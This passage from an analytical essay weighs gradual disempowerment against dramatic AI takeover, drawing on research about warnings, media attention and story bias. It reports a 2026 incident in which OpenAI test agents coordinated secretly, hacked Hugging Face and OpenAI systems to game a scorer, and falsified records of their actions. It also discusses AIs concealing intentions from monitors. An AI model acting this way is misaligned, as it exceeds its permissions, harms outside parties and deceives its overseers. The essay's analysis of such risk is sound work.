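Kulveit thinks many people avoid the problem by expecting some other part of society to solve it. They say the government will redistribute the money if AI takes people's jobs. They rely on democratic culture if the government stops listening to its citizens, and they hope for a political or economic solution if AI changes the culture. He calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but none of them helps if the economy, government and culture all need people less for the same reason.

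Kulveit's description of how people avoid the argument isn't evidence that the argument is right. One reader says he read the summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped, partly because he expected faster progress and more concentrated power. Another thinks most people don't have time to evaluate complicated theories. Kulveit says the post gives his own impressions, which his co-authors haven't agreed on, and ends by admitting he doesn't know what is really going on.

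One of his co-authors has listed ten ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment and still finds parts of the idea unclear. One of the ten closely follows their joint paper. In another, people merge with machines until little of the human part is left. The list also includes the popular worry that people will lose skills by relying on AI, but the co-author doesn't see why this would have to end in a complete loss of control.

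These versions differ on when the process begins. In Kulveit's short summary, institutions turn away from human interests once human thinking is no longer useful to them. His co-author suggests that advertising, corporate media and money in politics may already be disempowering people. If so, the process started long before anyone built powerful AI, and people have argued loudly about it for decades without calling it an existential catastrophe.

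They also emphasise different endings. Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment matters most if people don't lose control rapidly first. His co-author thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition causes both gradual disempowerment and reckless AI development until a rogue AI emerges. These views are compatible, but the second doesn't fit a quiet decline well, so not everyone who helped develop the idea expects the process to stay quiet.

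### Signs of a quiet decline or an open conflict

A society can be calm without being contented. Jedlička notes that revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, and cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are standing in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the riot stops after the first person. A survey of opinions would hardly distinguish the two crowds, because they differ only in one person's threshold.

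So one year without protests is weak evidence about the next. Changes over several years would be more informative. Jedlička's mechanisms and the scenario in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggest several things to watch.

| What to watch | Towards quiet decline | Towards open conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes over AI | They become rarer as employers need fewer workers | They spread, and different professions support each other |
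| Political parties | The main parties all favour faster automation | Voters divide into camps for and against AI |
| AI advisers | Customers choose flattering systems, and truthful ones disappear | People use unwelcome answers to organise opposition |
| Beliefs about the future | More people think it is fine for AI to replace humanity | More people see AI as a threat to their freedom |
| Differences between countries | Countries that restrict AI give up and copy the others | Countries form rival blocs with incompatible rules |

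None of these signs is decisive by itself. Strikes could become rarer because employers had accepted workers' demands, and parties might agree on automation because it was making almost everyone better off. It would help to know whether people who object to a use of AI can still get it changed. If a union won limits on automation and employers kept to them for years, its members would clearly still have some power.

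Governments and companies could also test whether they can still manage without AI. A hospital might run one department without it for a week, or a ministry might have its staff prepare part of the budget by themselves. If such tests became harder every year and nobody objected, that would point to a quiet decline. If people demanded that an organisation stop using AI and it refused, the conflict would be public. People would have noticed they were losing control, but perhaps too late to regain it.

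## Whether a dramatic catastrophe would be noticed in time and acted on

People could also notice a sudden catastrophe too late. An explosion gets everyone's attention, but attention only helps if it comes early and leads people to do something useful. The argument from spectacle assumes both in its last premise, that what is salient gets noticed and acted on.

### Four links

Four steps have to succeed for a warning to save people from an AI catastrophe. The chances below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

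| Link | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Signs appear before the point of no return | 60% | 60% |
| People read the signs correctly | 50% | 30% |
| They act together | 40% | 12% |
| Their action is enough | 50% | 6% |

None of these chances looks hopeless by itself, but multiplied together they come to only 6%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, each would have to be about 84%.

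A more dramatic sign would mainly help with the middle two links, by making people more likely to read it correctly and to act together. If those chances rose to 90% and 60%, the chance that all four links hold would still be only about 16%. Drama wouldn't help with the first link, because even a very dramatic sign can come after the point of no return. It may not help much with the last link either, since frightened people may still not know how to stop an AI.

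Multiplying a list of chances can make almost anything look unlikely, and the 6% covers only the cases in which a warning prevents the disaster. Disaster could also be avoided in other ways, such as a government restricting AI because voters were angry about losing their jobs, and so preventing a takeover that nobody had seen coming.

People might also get more than one warning. The last three links imply a 10% chance that people would respond adequately to any one sign. If ten signs appeared and the chances were independent, people would have about a 65% chance of responding adequately to at least one of them, or 39% after allowing for the possibility that no signs appear in time. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because the same companies, laws and rivalries would hinder each response. The chance of an adequate response therefore depends a lot on whether people learn from the first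 few signs.

### Would weaker AIs astonish people first?

Whether warning signs appear in time depends partly on *takeoff speed*, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano argued for a relatively slow takeoff in a 2018 essay and debated the question with Yudkowsky online in 2021.

Christiano predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy grows by 5% a year until everybody dies within three seconds.

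Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually in each field, including AI research. He predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before any AI could end the world. He also expected companies to invest so much that no single laboratory could easily leap ahead. Sudden jumps are easier in neglected fields, where one large team can do things nobody has paid for before.

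Yudkowsky agrees that every AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but he doubts that the predecessor's effect will be only slightly smaller. One of his examples is a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.1% smaller than the last, about 45 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 0.1% larger, there are about 22 billion. AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold, with little visible effect just below it.

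He makes the same point about chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. According to him, Christiano's essay replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage. This difference makes smooth progress more likely, but the example still shows that a fairly small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities.

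AI's progress might also barely show in the economy. Yudkowsky notes that people can already design a vaccine in a day and then spend far longer getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thinks many industries are like this. Christiano answers that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that at least some countries would probably allow it.

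Even a visible economic boom might not reveal what an AI intended. According to the argument from surprise, an AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions meant would avoid doing anything suspicious, whereas one slightly better at hiding could conceal everything and strike. Yudkowsky compares this to the attacks of September 11, 2001. No newspaper had carried a story one-tenth as big the year before. A smaller attack beforehand wouldn't have surprised him, but he doubts the world would have responded in proportion.

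Christiano's view leaves more time, though perhaps not much at the end. He imagines AI making the field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the series would end within a year of the first doubling. A parliament that waited for that first doubling before starting to write a law could easily finish too late.

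Events since 2021 have partly fit Christiano's view. He considered that year's coding assistants almost useless, and they have since improved in public. ChatGPT made many people take AI's dangers seriously for the first time, long before any AI could destroy the world. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who said he was more confident about the end than about the turbulent period before it. Christiano complained that he couldn't tell what such a view ruled out.

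Neither view fits the argument from spectacle very well. If Yudkowsky is right, the change would be astonishing, but people would have no time to respond. If Christiano is right, they would see many signs, but each new system might be only slightly more impressive than the last, so they could get used to even remarkable technology.

### What gets on the news

Even when a sign appears in time, the response may depend on what else is in the news. In 1998, a storm in India killed 250 people and made the evening news in the United States. Two days later, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and the victims received American aid. In May 1999, a similar storm killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, and the networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The ambassador made no declaration, and the victims got no relief from the US government.

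Two storms are weak evidence, but Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found the same pattern in about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The worst disasters attract both reporters and aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage, they looked for times when the news was full for reasons unrelated to how much help people needed.

They measured this by whether the disaster happened around the time of the Olympic Games, and by *news pressure*, the number of minutes that the networks gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. If victims were less likely to get aid during the Olympics, the most plausible reason was that sports coverage had displaced news of the disaster on television.

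A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These are large effects, since the networks covered only about 10% of the disasters and the United States sent relief to about 20%. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

News coverage probably made little difference to the worst disasters, which would have received relief anyway. It mattered most for borderline cases, which made the news only when little else was happening. For these, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 25 points.

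They also compared kinds of disaster. The last column below shows how many deaths each kind needed to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, after adjusting for the number of people affected, the country and the date.

| Disaster | Share that made the news | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
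| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages is much less precise than it looks. The sample included only 38 of them, and the networks covered about one. The ratio also grows exponentially with the estimated gap in coverage, which was 64 percentage points between volcanoes and food shortages. If the true gap were 54 points, which is well within the margin of error, the ratio would fall to about 7,500. (The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 40,000 for drought, but this seems to be a slip, because the table gives the much lower figure above.)

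Still, the general pattern is clear, and it holds outside the United States too. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign disasters got much more coverage if they were earthquakes, accidents or wildfires than if they were floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

This is good evidence that dramatic events attract attention and that attention can lead to action. However, the action in the American study was relief, which arrives after the damage has begun. Relief can help earthquake survivors, but human extinction would leave no one to help. To avoid an existential catastrophe, people have to act beforehand, and politicians have less reason to do that than to provide relief.

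*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending money on disaster relief but not for spending it on preparation. It estimates that a dollar of preparation prevents about 15 dollars of future damage. A government could therefore gain more votes by paying for relief after a disaster than by preventing much of the damage.

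Television news also gives more coverage to deaths than to other kinds of harm. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, while a tenfold increase in people affected raised it by three. An AI incident that revealed a serious danger without killing anyone might therefore get less attention than it deserved.

### Crises that build up in plain view

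A crisis can end dramatically and still be easy to ignore until then. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls a threat a *creeping crisis* if it develops over time, produces smaller incidents along the way, and gets some attention but no adequate response. For example, experts warned the Dutch government about violent drug gangs for years, but politicians didn't make the gangs a priority until September 2019, when the lawyer for a witness against a gang leader was murdered outside his home.

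In principle, a creeping crisis is easier to manage than a sudden one because authorities have more time. Boin and colleagues give several reasons why they may waste it. If authorities deal successfully with one symptom, people stop worrying and the underlying threat keeps growing. Politicians may avoid the subject because taking it seriously would mean admitting that they had neglected it. People may understand the danger but depend on what causes it, as they depend on cheap antibiotics and cars.

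Warnings can also fail because people misunderstand them. The Dutch had plenty of intelligence about a German invasion in 1940. But they had stayed neutral throughout the First World War and expected to do so again, so even an event as dramatic as an invasion came as a shock.

These examples show how warnings can fail, but not how often they do. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes a definition and research questions but doesn't test them. To estimate how often authorities ignore a threat, researchers would also have to count the threats that somebody dealt with early, which are harder to find because few people remember them.

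COVID-19 is the most useful example for the last two links, because almost everybody eventually noticed it. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that governments still let regulators work at a leisurely pace, and that rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. He expects governments to respond to AI in the same way. Even after a big shock, politicians might never discuss the policies favoured by people who worry about AI, who tend to imagine that such a shock would persuade everyone to adopt them.

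People sometimes respond to a danger without being told to. During the pandemic, many people avoided crowds once they heard that hospitals were filling up, so countries with and without lockdowns differed less than some forecasters expected. But each person could decide alone to stay at home, whereas nobody can stop a dangerous AI by personally avoiding it. A response to AI would therefore depend much more on companies and governments.

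### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but it hadn't asked them to attack a real company. Nobody died and people had time to investigate, so the incident was a warning.

The main events in the table come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

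| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool reports suspicious activity, and the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests start another message board |
| July 11 | Agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
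| July 19 | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public about the incident |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

About 1,200 agents joined the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI had trouble working out what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after an internal investigation. OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the attack when it found out that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

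The agents' motive was also easy to misread. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for the answers to their test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to get a passing score without solving them. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assignment.

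The attack was probably unnecessary. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. So hundreds of agents coordinated an attack skilfully because of a misunderstanding, which doesn't fit the picture of AI as either a brilliant strategist or a clumsy machine.

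The evidence was harder to interpret because the agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The three investigators also had far too many long transcripts to read during their six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

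The outside review had limits too. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it, and was unusually open with them. But they also admit they worried that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting outside reviews.

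Signs appeared well before the attack, and people at OpenAI saw them. They failed at the second of the four links because they didn't recognise how serious the signs were. OpenAI admitted that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios.

The decision to continue the test on June 27 may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight, because security tools raise many false alarms. If one alert in 100 comes before a serious break-in, and stopping a test loses a day's work, then stopping after every alert would lose 100 days for each break-in it prevented. A manager might reasonably decide that this isn't worth it if the worst outcome is the theft of another company's files, but it would be well worth it if the same kind of alert might come before an existential catastrophe.

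### The first response

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it apologized, and by late August it had paused some work on its models and delayed the release of a new one called Astra. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic and Meta had said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

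This is more than someone might expect from the study of disaster coverage, since the attack killed nobody. It suggests that an incident can change what a company does without killing many people. But the third link requires companies to act together. OpenAI's competitors could keep working during its pause, and the longer a pause lasts, the more the company that stops first loses.

The last step depends on what OpenAI changes. Its report found that training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In one case, an agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate, and training rewarded it for succeeding. If OpenAI closes the message board but training still rewards cheating, agents might find another way to cheat.

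It also isn't clear that anyone deliberately stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators don't know why so many of the agents' runs ended at the same time on July 12. Luck may be part of the reason the incident wasn't more harmful, or the agents may not have been trying to do anything worse.

### Why a final incident might be different

The break-in is evidence for Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would cause visible trouble before anything could destroy the world. METR has documented dozens of other incidents, so people may get many more chances to learn. If companies improve their monitoring after each incident, they should become more likely to interpret the next warning sign correctly.

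But these agents left behind tens of thousands of messages while trying to get a better test score. An AI preparing to seize power would have much stronger reasons to hide its activity. The falsified transcripts suggest that agents can already hide some of what they do, though these agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

People's record of catching AI systems that misbehave could also look better than it is. Suppose ten systems misbehave, and people catch nine of them because those systems make careless mistakes, while the tenth stays hidden. Anyone who studies the known cases will find that people eventually caught the AI every time, and may conclude that monitoring works, even though the missing case could be the most dangerous one.

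A survivable incident also gives people time to make mistakes. About eight weeks passed between the first sign OpenAI's staff saw and the company's public statement, and the detailed reports appeared five weeks later. During that time, Hugging Face could cancel credentials, OpenAI could call in outside experts, and everyone could correct their first impressions. If an AI could finish a takeover within a week, a similar delay would be fatal.

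Companies could save some of that time by deciding in advance which signs should stop a test. The staff on call on June 27 had to judge what an unfamiliar alert meant while the agents were still running. A rule that any unauthorised communication between agents ends the test would have let them stop it first and work out the meaning later. Several companies could adopt the same rule, so that none fell behind the others by following it. This would help with the second and third links, but not against an AI that gave no sign until it was ready.

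## Whether good stories distort the estimates

Investigators could check what happened at Hugging Face because the agents left records. Nobody has a record of an existential catastrophe, so people judge how likely one is partly by imagining it. The versions they remember best tend to be good stories, and some critics think this makes dramatic AI scenarios seem more likely than they are.

### Bostrom's argument

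Bostrom introduced good-story bias in 2002 by supposing that films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic. Writers choose plots that people will enjoy, and these need not be likely. On his account, we see the same exciting futures so often that they feel familiar, and we mistake familiarity for probability. Anyone who suspects they have this bias may want to believe a little more in boring hypotheses and a little less in dramatic ones.

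Bostrom's dramatic example is a film in which human heroes fight off monsters or robot warriors. His boring one is sudden extinction without warning or any successor civilisation, so "boring" doesn't mean slow here. Yudkowsky's hidden-bacteria scenario is much closer to this than to a robot war, although an AI would remain afterwards. As Bostrom points out, correcting for the bias could also raise the estimated probability of existential catastrophe as a whole, because fiction seems to favour happy endings.

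He said the evidence on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous. Many researchers believed that the public overestimated well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, but a study from around that time suggested that people's estimates were mostly rational. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites stronger evidence from 1979. Two researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, between the papers' selective coverage and people's errors about how common different causes of death were. But the coverage may not have caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting. Films might also influence people less than newspapers do, if people trust them less.

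The physicist and novelist John Cramer explained in 1990 why good storytelling gets in the way of accurate prediction (quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias). The table applies four of his points to AI.

| What a story needs | What we might underrate as a result | Scenario that would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspense, so no technology can be too powerful | An AI that wins before anyone can fight back | Sudden strike |
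| A world that readers recognise | Very strange technology | Sudden strike |
| Characters no cleverer than the writer | Plans that no human would think of | Sudden strike |
| A small group of people to follow | Changes that involve thousands of firms and officials | Gradual disempowerment |

Correcting for what makes a good story would therefore raise the estimated likelihood of MIRI's scenario at least as much as that of the slow ones. It would most lower the estimate for a long, fairly even war between people and robots, which hardly anyone who studies AI risk expects.

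### Why added details persuade

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found it among undergraduates, doctors and professional forecasters.

The forecasters were attending a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Some of them estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Nobody saw both versions. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect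 less than they would an ordinary average.)

The same study included two similar comparisons, the last of which used students.

| Event alone | Version with a cause | Estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | The Soviet Union also invades Poland | 0.14% and 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices also rise dramatically | 0.22% and 0.36% | 1.6 |
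| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 2.2% and 3.1% | 1.4 |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a break in relations. That high conditional probability raises people's estimate of both events happening, although the invasion itself was unlikely.

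The two averages can't both be right, but the error may be that the lower one is too low. Reading about Poland may have given forecasters a reason to expect a breakdown in relations, when the others hadn't thought of any. A story about AI could similarly show readers a danger they had missed, and they would then be right to worry more.

Here is the arithmetic for an AI scenario with five independent details, each of which has a 70% chance of being true:

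0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

If a story has five independent details, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the whole story has a 17% chance. Someone who finds every detail fairly convincing may still feel that the whole story is about 70% likely. However, the details of a good scenario are rarely independent. If the first has a 70% chance and each of the other four has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the whole story has a 46% chance.

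In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Writers who expect a slow catastrophe add details too. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 specifies how many jobs have disappeared, how much the richest people own and how many continents lose power. Each figure makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as she describes it.

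### Hollywood plots

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI in 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee objects that AI risk scenarios, like film plots, are too simple. He thinks it would be silly to dismiss them for being science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

Lee's main example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing. In the film, about six people design, build and run a machine for breaking German codes, and Turing has the decisive idea in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, and they refined their methods over months. He sees similar simplifications in the scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where one AI improves itself, quickly becomes far more intelligent than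 humans and gains control of the world.

Lee argues that AI already helps build its successors without any such turning point. He counted more than 30 places in a paper on Meta's Llama 3.1 where the company had used earlier models to filter or generate training data. Meanwhile, the number of people credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He expected AI to write more and more of the code while people continued to supervise.

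One of Lee's readers replies that self-improvement would become the dominant force only after AI had removed the last few human bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI does 90 days of the work almost instantly, the project still takes 10 days. If AI then takes over the rest, the whole project might take only minutes. Progress could therefore jump at the end even if AI had taken over the work gradually. Lee's history of Llama describes the early part of such a process, so we can't tell from it whether the jump would come.

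He also doubts that humanity would face a single AI, because developers have good commercial reasons to run many copies for different customers. A person will lose at chess to the best software but has a fair chance with the help of equally good software. Similarly, people could ask their own AI systems how to defend themselves against a hostile one. This works only if those systems are loyal and defence isn't much harder than attack.

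Finally, Lee thinks that stories make AI seem too much like an ambitious person. He imagines a scientific chatbot that offers to hack someone else's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, and he sees no reason to give it that power. OpenAI's agents have since done something similar at Hugging Face. Hundreds of them worked together, so running many copies of an AI doesn't guarantee that they will restrain each other. But the incident fits Lee's view that large numbers matter more than a lone genius.

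The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick makes a blunter version of the argument in *Domination*, where he describes a "Skynet fallacy", named after the AI in the *Terminator* films. He argues that fictional AI is inherently unlikely because writers design it to look interesting on screen. Like Yudkowsky, he doubts that an AI would build robot soldiers when methods that need fewer resources would work.

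Cost is a good reason to doubt the soldiers, whether or not anyone has made a film about them. Butterick himself expects AI to dominate people quietly. In his account, it emerges without anyone designing it, works by the simplest means, shows no symptoms for a long time, is "brutally stupid" and has no wish to dominate anyone. If these five details were independent and each had a 70% chance, his scenario would have the same 17% chance as the dramatic one. But he does link some of them, since an AI that relied on people would have a reason to avoid provoking them.

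### *Contagion* and Covid

*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* applies the criticism to forecasts in general. A poker player who makes bad predictions soon runs out of money, but someone who predicts the next 50 years may never face the consequences. Without quick feedback, people judge long-range forecasts more by their politics and by how well they work as stories. The post calls the preference for good stories *science fiction bias*.

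The desire for attention or money may add to the problem. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. He attributes this partly to vague theories and partly to people who see an opportunity in the turmoil around AI. That criticism applies to promises of an AI paradise as well as predictions of disaster.

The main example in *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* is the 2011 film *Contagion*, whose makers consulted an expert on smallpox. The post compares the film's fictional virus with Covid.

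| | *Contagion* | Covid, as the post describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatality rate | 25–30% in every age group | 0.005–1% for people under 70 |
| Time from infection to death | Within 48 hours | Usually at least two weeks |
| Spread | Many people in every country within weeks | Four months until lockdowns around the world |
| Society | Close to full collapse | Panic buying and some shortages |
| Restrictions in the United States | Very harsh quarantine in every city | Little serious enforcement |

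*Contagion* earned $136.5 million at the box office, and the post's author suspects that a film with the plot of the real pandemic would have earned much less. The author suggests being a little more sceptical of a prediction that meets all three of these conditions: it could be the plot of a successful book or film, people would say they were living in interesting times if it came true, and it would happen within the next three or four decades.

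Covid counts against this test. Someone in 2015 could have predicted that a new virus would kill millions of people and close schools across the world within ten years. All three answers would have been yes, but the prediction would have been right. The film exaggerated how deadly and fast the virus would be, but expecting a pandemic wasn't foolish.

The film *Contagion* got some of the duller parts of a pandemic right. Future Tense (2020), a newsletter about technology and society, noted that the film had anticipated the misinformation about medicines. The newsletter also argued that people who imagine technological horrors and wonders can overlook "more banal" tragedies. So fiction may include some ordinary failures and leave out others.

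One film and one pandemic can't show how strong the bias is. For a better test, researchers could collect old forecasts made at about the same time and ask readers who don't know the outcomes to rate them as stories. If the forecasts that made better stories came true less often than the forecasters expected, and the dull ones didn't, that would be good evidence of science fiction bias. The result would still be hard to apply to existential catastrophe, because the old forecasts couldn't include a correct prediction of one.

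### What the resemblance to fiction leaves out

Writers invent stories about AI turning on people partly because the idea is plausible. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum author skluug argued in 2022 that the basic concern needs only two premises: people may build AI more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. These premises explain both why the stories work and why researchers worry, so it would be odd to treat the stories as evidence against the worry.

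Skynet doesn't hate people, as skluug points out in response to critics who sometimes call *Terminator* unrealistic because real AI wouldn't. It sees them as a threat, and in the second film it fights back after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is close to the usual argument for why an AI with other goals might resist humans. The time travel is absurd, though, and the war is implausibly even because the story needs humans to have a chance; someone who expects superintelligence would consider the real danger "worse than Terminator".

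Comparing AI risk to *Terminator* can still confuse people. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends the comparison, but accepts that many people who saw the films long ago mainly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights. When they hear the comparison, they may reject the android and never consider the two premises.

A detailed scenario can also illustrate a broader claim. Yudkowsky and Soares intended their story of Sable this way, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it a "sci-fi parable". If we gave each of ten AI takeover scenarios a 3% chance, and no two could both happen, the chance of takeover would be at least 30%. Refuting one scenario would lower that by only three percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible,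 but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

They add that people tend to overrate the chance that a plan with several likely steps will succeed, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reader may therefore overestimate both an AI's chance of seizing power through a careful plan and a government's chance of preventing it with one.

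Calling a story an illustration doesn't stop it from influencing people. Someone who knows that Sable is invented may still find takeover more believable after reading about it. One precaution is to ask about numbers of cases, which makes the conjunction fallacy less common. A reader could imagine 100 worlds in which AI destroys humanity, then estimate how many involve a sudden attack and how many of those attacks use a new kind of weapon. The second number obviously can't be higher than the first, but a reader who estimates two separate percentages might give the more detailed scenario the higher one without noticing the mistake.

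Fiction also covers slow decline. *The predictive power of science fiction* (Ferguson, 2021) discusses *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a society whose people are comfortable and have little freedom. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people depend on a machine for everything and can't repair it when it begins to fail. Bostrom's "whimper" comes from a poem. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* points out that the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water is a myth, because real frogs jump out. People repeat it because it is a memorable warning about gradual danger.

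Gradual disempowerment could also be the plot of a successful novel and would make for interesting times, and its proponents think it could happen within a few decades. It therefore gets the same result as a robot uprising on the test for science fiction bias.

### How much to correct

Experiments on the conjunction fallacy give a rough idea of how much one vivid detail can inflate an estimate. The smallest and largest ratios in the earlier table are 1.4 and 3.4. Someone who treats a dramatic catastrophe and a quiet one as the only two possibilities could correct for good-story bias by dividing the odds of the dramatic one by either ratio.

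| Chance of the dramatic scenario before correction | After dividing the odds by 1.4 | After dividing the odds by 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 23% |
| 75% | 68% | 47% |
| 95% | 93% | 85% |

A correction of this size could change the mind of someone who thinks the dramatic scenario is slightly more likely, but it would make little difference to someone with strong reasons to expect that scenario.

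The true distortion could be larger. If an invasion of Poland accounted for half the chance of a break in relations, the forecasters should have judged the combination half as likely as the break alone, which would make their estimate almost seven times too high. A lifetime of films might also influence people more than one sentence in an experiment does. But people know that films are invented, and those who have heard of good-story bias may already have corrected for it. If they have, correcting again would make them underrate exciting scenarios.

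The correction also assumes that good stories have inflated only the estimate for the dramatic scenario. If familiar tales of decline have inflated the estimate for the quiet one by the same factor, the odds between the two shouldn't change. And if the dramatic scenario is a sudden death that nobody sees coming, Bostrom's argument would raise its probability.

Good-story bias is a reason to distrust how plausible a scenario feels, but it provides no information about AI. Two people could fully correct for the bias and still disagree, because one thinks a superintelligence could build molecular machinery in secret and the other thinks this would take years of visible laboratory work.

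## How much attention the undramatic scenarios deserve

People who want more work on undramatic scenarios often combine three claims: that an AI catastrophe would probably be undramatic, that too few people are preparing for that kind of catastrophe, and that an extra researcher would achieve more by studying it than by studying takeover. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Similarly, a doctor might do more good by studying a rare disease that everyone ignores than by studying a common one with thousands of specialists, unless the rare disease is untreatable.

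### How likely researchers think each scenario is

In August 2020, three researchers sent an online survey to 135 people at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the chance that each of several scenarios was responsible. The last column below wasn't part of the survey.

| Scenario | Average estimate | Likely course |
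|---|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% | Sudden |
| Many AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically (Christiano's "bang") | 16% | Slow, then sudden |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure (Christiano's "whimper") | 18% | Gradual |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% | Mostly violent |
| Something else | 25% | Unknown |

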